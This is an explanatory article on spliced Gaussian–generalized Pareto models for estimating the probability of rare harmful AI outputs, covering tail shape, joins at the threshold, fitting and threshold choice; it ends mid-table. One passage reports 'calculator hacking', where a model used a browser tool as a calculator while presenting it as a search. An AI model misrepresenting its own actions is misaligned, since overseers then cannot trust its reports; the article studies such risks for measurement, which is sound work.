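# Gaussian–Generalized Pareto spliced models and the probability of rare harmful AI outputs

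## What the model is asked to predict

A Gaussian–generalized Pareto spliced model is a probability distribution that follows the Gaussian (normal) distribution below a chosen threshold and the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) above it. The GPD is a family of curves that extreme value theory uses to describe the unusually large values of almost any quantity. Statisticians use this theory to study heatwaves, heavy rainfall and insurance losses, which are among the examples in Smith and Weissman's textbook *Extreme Values*. It can also be applied to AI if a grader scores how harmful each output of a language model is. The upper part of the distribution then gives the probability of an output worse than most or all of those in the test. No published study appears to have tested the complete splice on AI outputs, although several have tested its parts or similar distributions on language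 models.

### A harm too rare for the test

Such a model is needed because evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users. If a model produces some harm with probability one in a million per output, a test of 10,000 outputs would contain 0.01 harmful outputs on average, and about 99 in 100 such tests would contain none. A billion outputs would contain about a thousand.

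A clean test also does not show that the harm is as rare as one in a million. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 outputs would still find nothing about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence, a clean test of that size rules out only rates above 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the one-in-a-million rate. An evaluator needs about three million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a one-in-a-million harm.

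Direct counts from large samples have the same limit, but at lower probabilities. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations through a model before its release. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and it does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a rarer case, in which only one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would most likely include no such prompts, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

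### Scores, thresholds and exceedances

When a test finds no harmful outputs, yes-or-no labels discard most of the information, because ten thousand harmless outputs all get the same label even if some came close to harm. A severity score keeps that information by giving each output or prompt a number, with higher numbers meaning worse.

Take an invented example. A grader scores 10,000 outputs. Most of the scores lie between −3 and 5, the highest is about 10, and a score above 15 would mean a serious harm. The analyst sets a threshold, written u, at 5, and finds 200 outputs above it. Those 200 are the exceedances. The tail fraction, the probability that an output exceeds the threshold, is about 200/10,000, or 0.02. The quantity of interest is a tail probability: the probability that the score exceeds 15. Hu and Scarrott (2018), in *evmix*, a paper on software for such models, write it as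 a product:

P(score above 15) = P(score above 5) × P(score above 15, given that it is above 5)

The first factor, 0.02, comes directly from the data. None of the 200 exceedances reached 15, so the second factor has to be estimated from the generalized Pareto distribution instead of a direct count.

### The generalized Pareto tail

This distribution is chosen because of the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from the mid-1970s. The theorem describes the excesses over a threshold, which are the amounts by which observations exceed it. For many different starting distributions, as the threshold rises toward the top of the range, the distribution of the suitably rescaled excesses approaches a member of one small family, the generalized Pareto distributions. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages.

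Smith and Weissman report Pickands' proof that the theorem holds exactly when the largest value in a sample, after shifting and rescaling, has a limiting distribution as the sample grows. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, says this condition holds "for all common continuous distribution functions"; *Functional Peaks-over-threshold Analysis* (2020) describes it more cautiously as broadly but not universally satisfied. Some discrete distributions, such as the Poisson, fail it.

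For a score X and a level x above the threshold u, the GPD gives

P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) when ξ is not zero,

P(X > x, given X > u) = exp(−(x − u)/σ) when ξ is zero.

The scale parameter σ sets how far exceedances typically spread above the threshold. It is not the standard deviation of the Gaussian below the threshold. The shape parameter ξ (xi) determines how quickly the tail probability falls at values far above the threshold.

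When the shape ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, meaning that the tail probability falls off as a power of the score, as it does for Student's t distribution. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) notes that only moments of order below 1/ξ are finite, so the variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more. Insurance losses can be heavy-tailed. Smith and Weissman discuss one oil company's 393 claims over 15 years, in which the largest claim made up 26% of the total amount and the ten largest made up 55%.

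When the shape ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so each further step of the same length divides the probability by the same factor. A negative shape gives a bounded tail, which ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold. The uniform distribution, for example, has a shape of −1.

Small differences in the shape parameter greatly change the predicted probability of values far above the threshold. The table continues the invented example, with a threshold of 5, a tail fraction of 0.02 and a scale of 1.

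| Shape ξ | Expected number of the 200 exceedances above 7 | Highest possible score | Probability of a score above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | none | 1 in 51,000 |
| 0 | 27 | none | 1 in 1.1 million |
| −0.05 | 24 | 25 | 1 in 52 million |
| −0.1 | 21 | 15 | 0 |

Extrapolation relies on what Hu and Scarrott call threshold stability. If the scores above u follow a GPD exactly, then the scores above any higher threshold v also follow one, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). Moderately bad outputs would then help estimate the shape of the tail that contains the worst ones. But the theorem describes a limit, so at a finite threshold the GPD is generally an approximation. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) argues that this approximation should be good near the threshold, but that far above it there is too little data to learn how the scale behaves.

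The Gaussian itself shows how this can go wrong. Its limiting shape is zero, the same as the exponential's, but its scale keeps shrinking as the threshold rises, so its tail always bends below the exponential curve. Suppose an analyst places a threshold two standard deviations above the mean of a true Gaussian, matches an exponential tail to the average excess there, and extends it to five standard deviations. The resulting probability is about 25 times too high. The theorem still holds, but a threshold of two standard deviations is too low for its limit to give a good approximation at five.

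### Why the Gaussian needs a separate tail

A single Gaussian fitted to every score can roughly match the share of outputs above the threshold, yet give extreme scores a far lower probability than an exponential tail does. In the example, a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 puts 2.3% of outputs above the threshold of 5, close to the observed 2%. But a score of 15 is seven standard deviations above the mean, so the Gaussian probability of a score at least that high is about one in 800 billion. With an exponential tail starting at 5, it is one in 1.1 million.

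The ordinary outputs, 9,800 of the 10,000, largely determine the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation, and those two numbers fix its whole upper tail. If the worst outputs arise differently from the ordinary ones (from a rare sort of prompt, say), the Gaussian has no free parameter to represent the difference. This problem appeared in Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts, where a Gaussian fitted to all the scores underestimated the worst risk in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for a line fitted to the ten highest scores.

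A splice gives the tail its own parameters and keeps the Gaussian for the body, where there is plenty of data. An analyst can estimate the tail probability without modeling the body, by counting the fraction of observations in the tail and fitting a GPD to the exceedances alone. Hu and Scarrott explain that including the body gives a complete distribution in which the threshold can be estimated as another parameter, so the estimated tail probability can reflect uncertainty about where the tail begins. However, a badly chosen body can distort the tail estimate, especially in versions where the body also determines the tail fraction.

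### Three meanings of a rare harmful output

"One in a million" can mean different things for a language model, because users' prompts vary and the model usually samples its answer at random.

A prompt's query risk is the probability that it produces a harmful output when the model samples an answer. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and they estimate it for some prompts by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. The overall harm rate is the average query risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn prompt, answered once, produces a harmful output. The worst query risk is the highest query risk among some number of prompts. Knowing one of these two quantities may reveal very little about the other.

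Suppose every prompt to model A has a query risk of one in a million, while for model B one prompt in a million always produces harm and the rest never do. Both models have an overall harm rate of one in a million, and both will almost certainly cause harm at least once over ten million random prompts. But the highest query risk among those prompts is one in a million for A and almost certainly 1 for B. Someone who finds a harmful prompt for B can reuse it at will, and a developer who finds it first can block it. A has no particular prompt to block, and anyone who repeats an ordinary question a few million times will probably get the harmful answer.

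Jones and colleagues found something close to model A in their experiments, where the chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries could be high even when no single query had a high risk.

The analyst's choice of what to score determines which of these quantities a tail model predicts. If each score belongs to one random answer to one random prompt, and the level x marks the start of harm, the tail probability is the overall harm rate. If each score is a prompt's query risk, or some transformation of it, the tail probability is the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a given level. Jones and colleagues use the level that one prompt in n exceeds to forecast the worst query risk among n prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate setting in which the model chooses its most likely next token at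 every step, so each prompt has a single answer and only the choice of prompt is random.

In every case, the estimated probability also depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs artificially and warn against reading the resulting probabilities as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Similarly, a tail probability estimated from deliberately hostile prompts applies only to hostile prompts, even if the curve fits well.

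### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a calibrated analyst assigns each of many harms a probability of one in a million per output, those harms should occur on average about once each per million outputs. A single forecast followed by a month without the harm is very little evidence of calibration.

When a behaviour is common enough to count, its forecast rate is easy to compare with the rate observed after release. OpenAI calls closeness between the two "rate calibration" and treats it as the highest standard for its forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the same method, reports one forecast that was far too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action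 as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2. The error was found quickly because 35 in 100,000 is frequent enough to measure. For a harm expected once in a million outputs, the same check needs at least several million outputs.

A curve can fit the existing scores well without being calibrated for much higher ones. In the table above, the expected number of exceedances beyond 7 rises only from 24 to 32 as the shape goes from −0.05 to 0.1, and random variation in that count is about five either way. Any of those curves could therefore appear to describe the 200 exceedances well. But their probabilities for a score above 15 differ by a factor of about a thousand, so at most one of them can be calibrated there.

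Formal tests of fit do not solve this problem. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fitted GPDs to toxicity scores for a small language model, with and without random noise in its inputs. With 2,000 prompts per condition, which gave 100 exceedances each, the estimated shape was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, and both fits comfortably passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the estimates were 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it.

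## Joining the Gaussian body to the Pareto tail

The simplest way to join a Gaussian to a GPD is to switch from one to the other at the threshold. Hu and Scarrott trace this kind of splice to a 2004 paper by Behrens, Lopes and Gamerman. Later authors have changed how the two curves meet, usually to make the join smoother. Some of these changes are barely visible in the curve but change the probability of an extreme score by a factor of thirty or more, or reduce it to zero.

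### Two ways to set the tail fraction

Let H(x) be the Gaussian probability of a score no higher than x, and let G(x) be the GPD probability that a score above the threshold u is no higher than x. G is zero at u and rises toward 1 above it. F(x), the probability of a score no higher than x under the spliced model, has two common versions.

In one version, the Gaussian determines the tail fraction:

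F(x) = H(x) for x ≤ u,

F(x) = H(u) + [1 − H(u)] G(x) for x > u.

The spliced model keeps the Gaussian unchanged below the threshold u. Above u, it distributes the Gaussian's tail probability, 1 − H(u), according to the GPD.

In the other version, the tail fraction is a separate parameter, φ (phi):

F(x) = (1 − φ) H(x)/H(u) for x ≤ u,

F(x) = (1 − φ) + φ G(x) for x > u.

Analysts normally set φ to the observed share of exceedances. The factor (1 − φ)/H(u) then rescales the Gaussian curve so that the body has total probability 1 − φ. If φ equals 1 − H(u), the two versions are identical.

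Above the threshold, both versions reduce to the same product as before:

P(X > x) = tail fraction × [1 − G(x)].

The Gaussian's mean and standard deviation do not appear in G, so they can affect tail probabilities only through the tail fraction. For example, a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 puts 2.3% of scores above 5, and so does a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Although the two describe ordinary outputs very differently, they give identical probabilities for every score above 5 when the same GPD is attached there. If φ is a free parameter, the body has no effect above a given threshold. But when the analyst estimates the threshold from the same data, a poorly fitting body can shift that estimate and so affect the tail indirectly.

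Hu and Scarrott illustrate the Gaussian-based version with a standard normal body (mean 0, standard deviation 1), a threshold of 1.5, a scale σ of 0.4 and a shape ξ of zero. The normal distribution puts 0.0668 of its probability above 1.5, so the probability of a score above 4 is

0.0668 × exp(−(4 − 1.5)/0.4) = 0.0668 × 0.00193 = 0.00013,

or about 1 in 7,800. Without the splice, the normal distribution gives 0.00003, about 1 in 32,000. The splice therefore makes a score above 4 about four times as likely.

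An error in the tail fraction multiplies the probability of every extreme score by the same factor. In the invented example of the graded outputs, the observed and Gaussian tail fractions were close, at 2% and 2.3%, so choosing between them made little difference. But if the Gaussian that best fitted the ordinary outputs had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would put only 0.4% of scores above 5, and using that fraction would make every tail probability about five times too low.

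The observed share avoids this risk. Its random error is about 7% with 200 exceedances, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the shape. In a conference talk, *Extreme Value Mixture Modelling*, Scarrott and Hu (2013) recommend the Gaussian-based tail fraction when the body model is correct and the free one in general. For severity scores, we rarely have reason to be sure that the body is Gaussian.

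### Removing the step at the threshold

In both versions F is continuous, but the height of the density curve can jump at the threshold. In Hu and Scarrott's example, the density is 0.130 just below the threshold and 0.0668/0.4 = 0.167 just above it, an increase of 29%. Few real quantities would have such a jump exactly where an analyst put the threshold, so some models add a constraint to remove it.

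The density of a GPD at its threshold is 1/σ. If h is the Gaussian density, the two curves meet when

σ = [1 − H(u)]/h(u) with the Gaussian-based tail fraction,

σ = φ H(u)/[(1 − φ) h(u)] with a free tail fraction.

The constraint removes one parameter, but it makes the scale of the tail depend on the Gaussian density at the threshold. The sizes of the exceedances, the only direct evidence about extreme scores, then mainly help estimate the shape.

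In Hu and Scarrott's example, the constraint raises the scale from 0.4 to 0.516. If the shape stays at zero, the probability of a score above 4 rises from 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 1,900. In the graded-outputs example, where the observed tail fraction is 2%, the constraint instead lowers the scale from 1 to 0.74. The probability of a score above 15 then falls from 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 38 million, without any new information about extreme outputs. Refitting the shape could undo part of the change, but the shape would then be compensating for a scale that the exceedances did not support.

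### Matching the slope as well

Even when the heights match, the curve may have a corner at the threshold. Removing it requires matching the slopes too. If the tail fraction is the Gaussian's own, matching both makes the shape parameter negative.

The algebra is shortest if scores are in standard deviations from the Gaussian's mean, so that the body is a standard normal. The slope of the normal density at u is −u h(u), and the slope of the GPD density at its threshold is −(1 + ξ)/σ². The two conditions are then

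[1 − H(u)]/σ = h(u) for the heights,

[1 − H(u)] (1 + ξ)/σ² = u h(u) for the slopes.

Dividing the slope condition by the height condition gives (1 + ξ)/σ = u. Substituting the value of σ from the height condition gives

ξ = u [1 − H(u)]/h(u) − 1.

For a normal distribution, [1 − H(u)]/h(u) is less than 1/u at every positive u, so ξ is negative for every threshold above the mean. (A threshold at or below the mean makes it −1 or lower.)

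The reason is easiest to see at the 95th percentile, where u is 1.645. An exponential curve that starts at the normal's height there and has 5% of the probability under it must fall at a relative rate of 2.06 per standard deviation, while the normal curve falls at only 1.64 at that point. A GPD that starts at the same height with this gentler slope would have too much area under it if it continued like an exponential, so it has to drop faster later and reach zero at a finite score.

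At this threshold the scale is 0.485 and the shape is about −0.20, so the distribution ends at 1.645 + 0.485/0.203, or about 4.04 standard deviations above the mean. Even a true normal distribution exceeds that point about once in 37,000 draws. The limit rises with the threshold. It is 5.28 at the 99th percentile, where the shape is −0.13, and 6.70 at the 99.9th percentile, where the shape is −0.08.

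The table shows what the constraints do to Hu and Scarrott's example, with the threshold at 1.5 throughout.

| Model | Scale σ | Shape ξ | Highest possible score | Probability of a score above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal, no splice | n/a | n/a | none | 1 in 32,000 |
| Splice without constraints | 0.40 | 0 | none | 1 in 7,800 |
| Heights match, shape kept at zero | 0.52 | 0 | none | 1 in 1,900 |
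| Heights and slopes match | 0.52 | −0.23 | 3.78 | 0 |

The upper limit in the last row comes from the curvature of the Gaussian at the threshold and is unrelated to how bad an output could be. An upper limit can still make sense. Fackler (2025) points out in *Reinventing Pareto*, a study of spliced models for insurance, that most real losses must have one, if only because insured sums are finite. A severity score may have a maximum too.

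For the graded outputs, a smooth join at 5 with the Gaussian's tail fraction of 2.3% puts the limit at 10.4, just above the highest score in the sample and far below the 15 that marks serious harm. With the observed tail fraction of 2%, the limit is 7.8, although the sample already contains a score of about 10. To fit these data with a smooth join, an analyst would have to move the threshold or distort the Gaussian.

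The unconstrained splice with a Gaussian-based tail fraction has five parameters: the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation, the threshold, and the Pareto tail's scale and shape. Matching the heights and slopes of the two densities at the threshold determines the scale and shape from the other three parameters, so the tail loses the separate parameters that were the reason for using a splice.

A smooth join with a heavy tail is possible if the tail fraction φ is free. The relation (1 + ξ)/σ = u still holds, but σ now depends on φ. With the threshold u at 1.645, a tail fraction of 5% gives a shape ξ of −0.20, 6% gives −0.03 and 7% gives 0.14. The share of scores above the threshold would then determine how heavy the tail is, which is a problem because that share contains no information about how far above the threshold the scores lie.

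### The hybrid Pareto

*A hybrid Pareto model for asymmetric fat-tailed data* (Carreau and Bengio, 2009) introduces a distribution, the hybrid Pareto, that also matches both height and slope at the threshold, but keeps the shape as a free parameter and lets the two conditions determine the threshold and the scale. To make this possible, it drops the usual tail fraction. It joins the part of the Gaussian below the threshold, which has probability H(u), to a full GPD, which has probability 1, and divides the result by 1 + H(u) so that the total probability is 1.

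In the same standard units, matching the heights now requires 1/σ = h(u), and matching the slopes again requires (1 + ξ)/σ = u. Together they give

u = (1 + ξ) h(u).

Writing out the normal density and squaring both sides turns this into

u² exp(u²) = (1 + ξ)²/(2π).

The Lambert W function solves equations of this kind, since W(y) is the number w for which w exp(w) = y. So the threshold is u = √W((1 + ξ)²/(2π)), and the scale is σ = (1 + ξ)/u. The documentation of Phat, a software package for modeling stock returns, gives matching expressions and credits them to Carreau and Bengio.

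For a shape of 0.2, the threshold is only 0.44 standard deviations above the Gaussian's mean, and the scale is 2.76 standard deviations. The tail holds 1/(1 + H(u)) of the probability, or about 60%. For a shape of 0.4, the threshold formula gives 0.494, which matches an example in R Documentation's *Hybrid Pareto Extreme Value Mixture Model*.

Other shapes give similar results. A shape of zero puts the threshold at 0.37 and 61% of the probability in the tail. Even a shape of 1, which makes the mean infinite, moves the threshold only to 0.65 and leaves 57% in the tail. The shape would have to be about 15 to place the threshold at the Gaussian's 95th percentile. H(u) is always below 1, so the tail always contains more than half of the probability.

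The case for using a GPD is weaker when most observations exceed the threshold, because the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies the GPD only above a high threshold. When an analyst fits the hybrid to severity scores, the shape parameter then has to describe a large share of the ordinary outputs as well as the worst ones. Since there are far more ordinary outputs, they may largely determine the estimate used to extrapolate to a one-in-a-million harm.

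The hybrid also cannot be symmetric. Its density peaks at the Gaussian's mean, and the probability below that peak is 0.5/(1 + H(u)), which always lies between a quarter and a third, whereas a symmetric distribution with a single peak would have half. If most scores follow a bell curve and only a few are extreme, the hybrid fits the bell curve badly.

Carreau and Bengio intended the hybrid to be used in mixtures as well as on its own. In *A Hybrid Pareto Model for Conditional Density Estimation of Asymmetric Fat-Tail Data* (2007), they combined several hybrids in a weighted mixture whose parameters depended on other variables. This mixture achieved a higher likelihood on their data than the competing methods they tried. Several components can together form a body that no single hybrid could match. In *Extreme Value Mixture Modelling with Simulation Study and Applications in Finance* (2013),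 a thesis that reviews and tests these models, Hu notes that the component with the heaviest tail eventually dominates, while the others still affect the curve at less extreme values. The analyst must also choose how many components to use.

### Smooth transitions and other bodies

Another way to avoid a step is to blend the two curves gradually. Frigessi, Haug and Rue proposed a model of this kind in the early 2000s, with a Weibull distribution as the body. Its density is

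f(x) = {[1 − p(x)] h(x) + p(x) g(x)}/Z,

where h is now the Weibull density, g is the density of a GPD that starts at zero, and Z makes the total probability equal to 1. The weight p(x) rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the score increases, following the distribution function of a Cauchy distribution. Low scores therefore depend mostly on the Weibull and high scores mostly on the GPD.

This removes the step and the need to choose a threshold. But the GPD now covers the whole range, so ordinary scores influence its shape. Hu warns that the body, the tail and the weight can affect one another. The fitted transition can also become so narrow that the model is nearly an abrupt splice again. Holden and Haug's interval transition model limits the blending to an interval around a threshold, so scores above the interval follow the GPD alone. Hu and Scarrott's software includes a version with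 a Gaussian body.

Another option is to put an exponential segment between the Gaussian and the GPD, which can match the Gaussian's slope at one end and the GPD's at the other. A heavy tail can then start high up without a corner in the density, and without taking more than half of the probability, which it does in the hybrid Pareto.

These models all change the join, but if the Gaussian describes ordinary scores poorly, the analyst needs a different body. Common replacements are the gamma, Weibull and log-normal distributions for positive scores and the beta distribution for scores between 0 and 1. Insurance researchers have tried many more. Fackler cites an inventory of over 250 spliced distributions, all of which its compilers applied to data. If scores have extreme values at both ends, putting a GPD on each side of the Gaussian keeps unusually low scores from inflating the Gaussian's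 standard deviation.

A kernel density estimate assumes no particular formula for the body. It places a small bump at each observation and averages the bumps into a smooth curve, so it can fit a body that is lopsided or has several peaks. The main setting is the width of the bumps. A heavy lower tail can make the usual estimate of that width too large, and adding a second GPD at the lower end corrects this. If scores cannot go below zero, bumps near zero extend into negative values, and boundary-corrected versions prevent this. The method is slower than fitting a Gaussian. In 2013, Hu needed about 30 seconds to fit a kernel body with a GPD tail to 1,000 observations, and about 10 minutes for 5,000.

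### How the joins compare in simulations

Hu tested many of these models on artificial data, where the correct answers are known. Hu drew 100 samples of 1,000 observations from each of several distributions, then repeated this with samples of 5,000. Each model estimated the levels that 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the population exceed. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error size, for samples of 1,000 from three of the distributions: a normal with standard deviation 3, a heavy-tailed Student's t with three degrees of freedom, and a Gumbel, which is lopsided with a roughly exponential upper tail.

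| Model | Normal: 10% level | Normal: 0.1% level | Student's t: 10% level | Student's t: 0.1% level | Gumbel: 10% level | Gumbel: 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian body, free tail fraction | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 2.59 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian body, Gaussian-based tail fraction | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 2.83 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian body, free tail fraction, heights match | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 2.43 | 0.13 | 1.05 |
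| Hybrid Pareto | 1.29 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 2.77 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Kernel body, free tail fraction | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 2.54 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The results at the 10% level support a free tail fraction. Using the Gaussian's tail fraction roughly doubled the error when the population was a Student's t or a Gumbel, and reduced it slightly when the population was normal.

Constraining the heights to match helped a little with the Student's t but made the Gumbel estimates worse, and more data did not solve the problem. With 5,000 observations from the Gumbel, the error at the 1% level was 0.31 with the constraint and 0.14 without it. Hu concluded that the constraint offers little benefit and is best avoided when the body is wrong.

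The hybrid Pareto did worst at the 10% level. Its error for the Student's t was 2.43, larger than the correct value of 1.64, and the error grew to 2.91 with samples of 5,000. Random error should shrink with more data, so this growth suggests that the model has the wrong form. The hybrid came closest to the other models on the Gumbel, which has 37% of its probability below its peak, close to the hybrid's maximum of a third.

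Hu also separated the effect of the missing tail fraction from that of the smoothness constraints. For the normal population, the hybrid's error at the 10% level was 1.29. Dropping the slope condition but still omitting the tail fraction raised it to 1.62. Restoring the tail fraction and matching only the heights reduced it to 0.16. The missing tail fraction therefore accounts for most of the error.

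At the 0.1% level, the models' errors were much closer. For the Student's t, all five had errors between 2.4 and 2.8, about a quarter of the correct value of 10.2. A sample of 1,000 contains on average only one observation beyond that level, so uncertainty about the tail outweighed the differences between the joins. With 5,000 observations, the error was 1.05 with the kernel body and 1.80 with the Gaussian body and a free tail fraction, so a better body can still help at that level. A one-in-a-million harm is a thousand times rarer than the rarest level tested.

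## Fitting the model and choosing the threshold

To fit the spliced model, an analyst must estimate the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation, the tail fraction φ, the scale σ, the shape ξ and the threshold u. The first five are fairly easy to estimate once the threshold is fixed. The threshold is much harder to choose because it is rarely clear from a sample where a generalized Pareto tail begins, and reasonable choices can give tails that range from heavy to bounded.

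### The likelihood

The usual method is maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed scores under those values, and the analyst looks for the values that make it as large as possible. Suppose k of the n scores lie above u. With a free tail fraction, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = (n − k) log(1 − φ) + k log φ + Σ log[h(x)/H(u)] + Σ log g(x).

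The first sum runs over the scores at or below u, and the second over the exceedances. As before, h and H are the Gaussian density and distribution function. The GPD density g is

g(x) = (1/σ) (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1 − 1/ξ).

This formula assumes that the scores are independent. Ten answers to the same prompt would usually violate that assumption.

For a given threshold, the problem splits into three separate fits. The tail fraction appears only in the first two terms, whose sum is largest when φ = k/n, the observed share of exceedances. The Gaussian's mean and standard deviation appear only in the first sum, and σ and ξ only in the second. If the Gaussian determines the tail fraction instead, its fitted mean and standard deviation depend on the number of exceedances, but still not on their sizes. Forcing the densities to meet at the threshold makes σ depend on the Gaussian, so the Gaussian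 and the tail can no longer be fitted separately.

No formula gives the best σ and ξ, so software searches for them numerically. The search needs a lower limit on the shape ξ because, when ξ is below −1, the GPD density rises without limit toward the upper end of the tail. The software could then make the likelihood arbitrarily large by placing that end just above the highest score. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015) point out in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* that the usual theory for the uncertainty of the estimates also requires ξ to be above −1/2.

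The body model lets us estimate the threshold by likelihood too. A GPD fitted on its own might use 200 exceedances at one threshold and 100 at a higher one, and likelihoods for different sets of data are not comparable. The splice assigns a density to all n scores at every threshold, so its likelihoods can be compared across thresholds.

### Searching over thresholds

Hu and Scarrott recommend a grid search:

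1. Choose a grid of plausible thresholds. For the 10,000 graded outputs, it might run from 3 to 6.4 in steps of 0.2. A common suggestion is to keep at least 50 exceedances, and with an exponential tail about 50 of the 200 scores above 5 would also exceed 6.4.
2. At each threshold, fit the Gaussian, the tail fraction and the GPD.
3. Record the highest log-likelihood reached at each threshold. These values form the profile likelihood of the threshold.
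4. Select the threshold where the profile likelihood is highest, and check that it is not at the edge of the grid.
5. Hold that threshold fixed and report the other estimates, or use it as the starting point for a search over all the parameters at once.

Searching over all the parameters from the start can miss the best fit, because the likelihood often has many local modes, which are peaks lower than the highest one, and a standard optimiser climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak and stops. When the threshold moves past an observation, that observation switches from the GPD to the Gaussian, and the likelihood can jump. There may also be no clear peak to find, because once the threshold is high enough for the GPD to fit well, the GPD fits about equally well at every higher threshold.

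Hu and Scarrott use daily returns on the Standard and Poor's stock index to show that the search for a threshold can stop at a local mode. Their software started the threshold at the 90th percentile, 0.915, and stopped at 0.896, while a grid search on the same data selected 0.2. Hu's simulations comparing the different joins also started from the 90th percentile without a grid search, so some of those fits may have stopped at a local mode. Hu repeated part of the work with Bayesian methods and reached the same broad conclusions.

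If the selected threshold is held fixed, the standard errors of the other parameters leave out the uncertainty about the threshold. A final search over all the parameters gives a standard error for the threshold, but Hu and Scarrott knew of no study of whether such standard errors are reliable.

### A prior on the threshold

Bayesian fitting deals with both problems. Behrens, Lopes and Gamerman (2004) treated the threshold as an unknown parameter with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior distribution. A computer then draws thousands of parameter sets from the posterior, each with its own threshold, and calculates a tail probability from each. The spread of those probabilities includes uncertainty about the threshold, and the method does not depend on finding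 a single highest peak.

Averaging over the posterior usually raises the estimated probability of an extreme event. Suppose the posterior for the graded outputs gave equal weight to shapes of 0 and 0.1. The probability of a score above 15 is 1 in 1.1 million with a shape of 0 and 1 in 51,000 with a shape of 0.1. The average is about 1 in 98,000, and nearly all of it comes from the heavier tail.

A prior can also exclude thresholds that are clearly too low. But if the Gaussian fits the ordinary scores badly, the likelihood can strongly favour a threshold that is wrong for the tail, and the posterior will then concentrate narrowly around that threshold. A strict prior can prevent this, but then the analyst has largely chosen the threshold in advance.

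### Bias, variance and diagnostic plots

Every method of choosing a threshold must balance bias against variance. If the threshold is too low, the tail includes scores for which the GPD is a poor approximation, which biases the estimated shape. If it is too high, few exceedances remain, and the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. At a fixed threshold, collecting more scores reduces the variance but does not remove the bias, so a large sample can give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

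The traditional way to find a balance is to look at plots. A mean-excess plot, also called a mean residual life plot, shows the average excess over each possible threshold v. If the scores above u follow a GPD with a shape below 1, then for every higher threshold v

average excess over v = [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ).

For a generalized Pareto tail, the mean excess over the threshold, plotted against the threshold, is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line rises for a heavy tail, stays level for an exponential one and falls for a bounded one. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is straight.

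A parameter-stability plot shows the estimated shape at each threshold, with a confidence interval. Because a GPD keeps the same shape above any higher threshold, the estimates should level off once the threshold is high enough. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees, within sampling error, with those at all higher thresholds.

This rule is hard to apply. The data above a high threshold are also above every lower one, so estimates at neighbouring thresholds move together and can look stable by chance. The intervals also widen as the threshold rises, until almost any parameter value falls inside them. In *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) drew a stability plot for 1,000 simulated values whose true threshold was 1.0. The plot appeared to allow any threshold above 0.3.

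With real data, the estimated shape can be even more sensitive to the threshold. For 154 peak flows of the River Nidd in England, low thresholds gave an estimated shape of about 0.5 and high ones about −0.5. For rainfall data from Fort Collins, Colorado, Scarrott and Hu used a mean-excess plot to pick three candidate thresholds and obtained shapes of 0.21, 0.17 and 0.003. Zhou found similar instability in the toxicity scores of a language model.

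Formal tests remove only part of the subjectivity in choosing a threshold. Northrop and Coleman developed a test that gives each candidate threshold a p-value for whether the shape parameter is constant above it. Northrop and colleagues applied the test to storm wave heights in the North Sea. Choosing the lowest threshold with a p-value above 0.05 gave a very low threshold, while looking for a sharp rise in the p-values gave one near the 70th percentile.

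### The Standard and Poor's example

Hu and Scarrott's stock-market example shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. They studied the upper tail of daily log returns (close to daily percentage changes) from 1960 to 1987, when the largest gain was about 5%. For simplicity, they ignored the tendency of large changes to occur close together. The mean-excess plot suggested thresholds of 0.4, 1.5 and 2.6, and the stability plot suggested 0.4, 1.8 and 2.7.

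| Threshold | Scale σ | Shape ξ | Standard error of ξ | Highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.024 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.077 | 0.070 | none |
| 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.098 | 0.102 | none |
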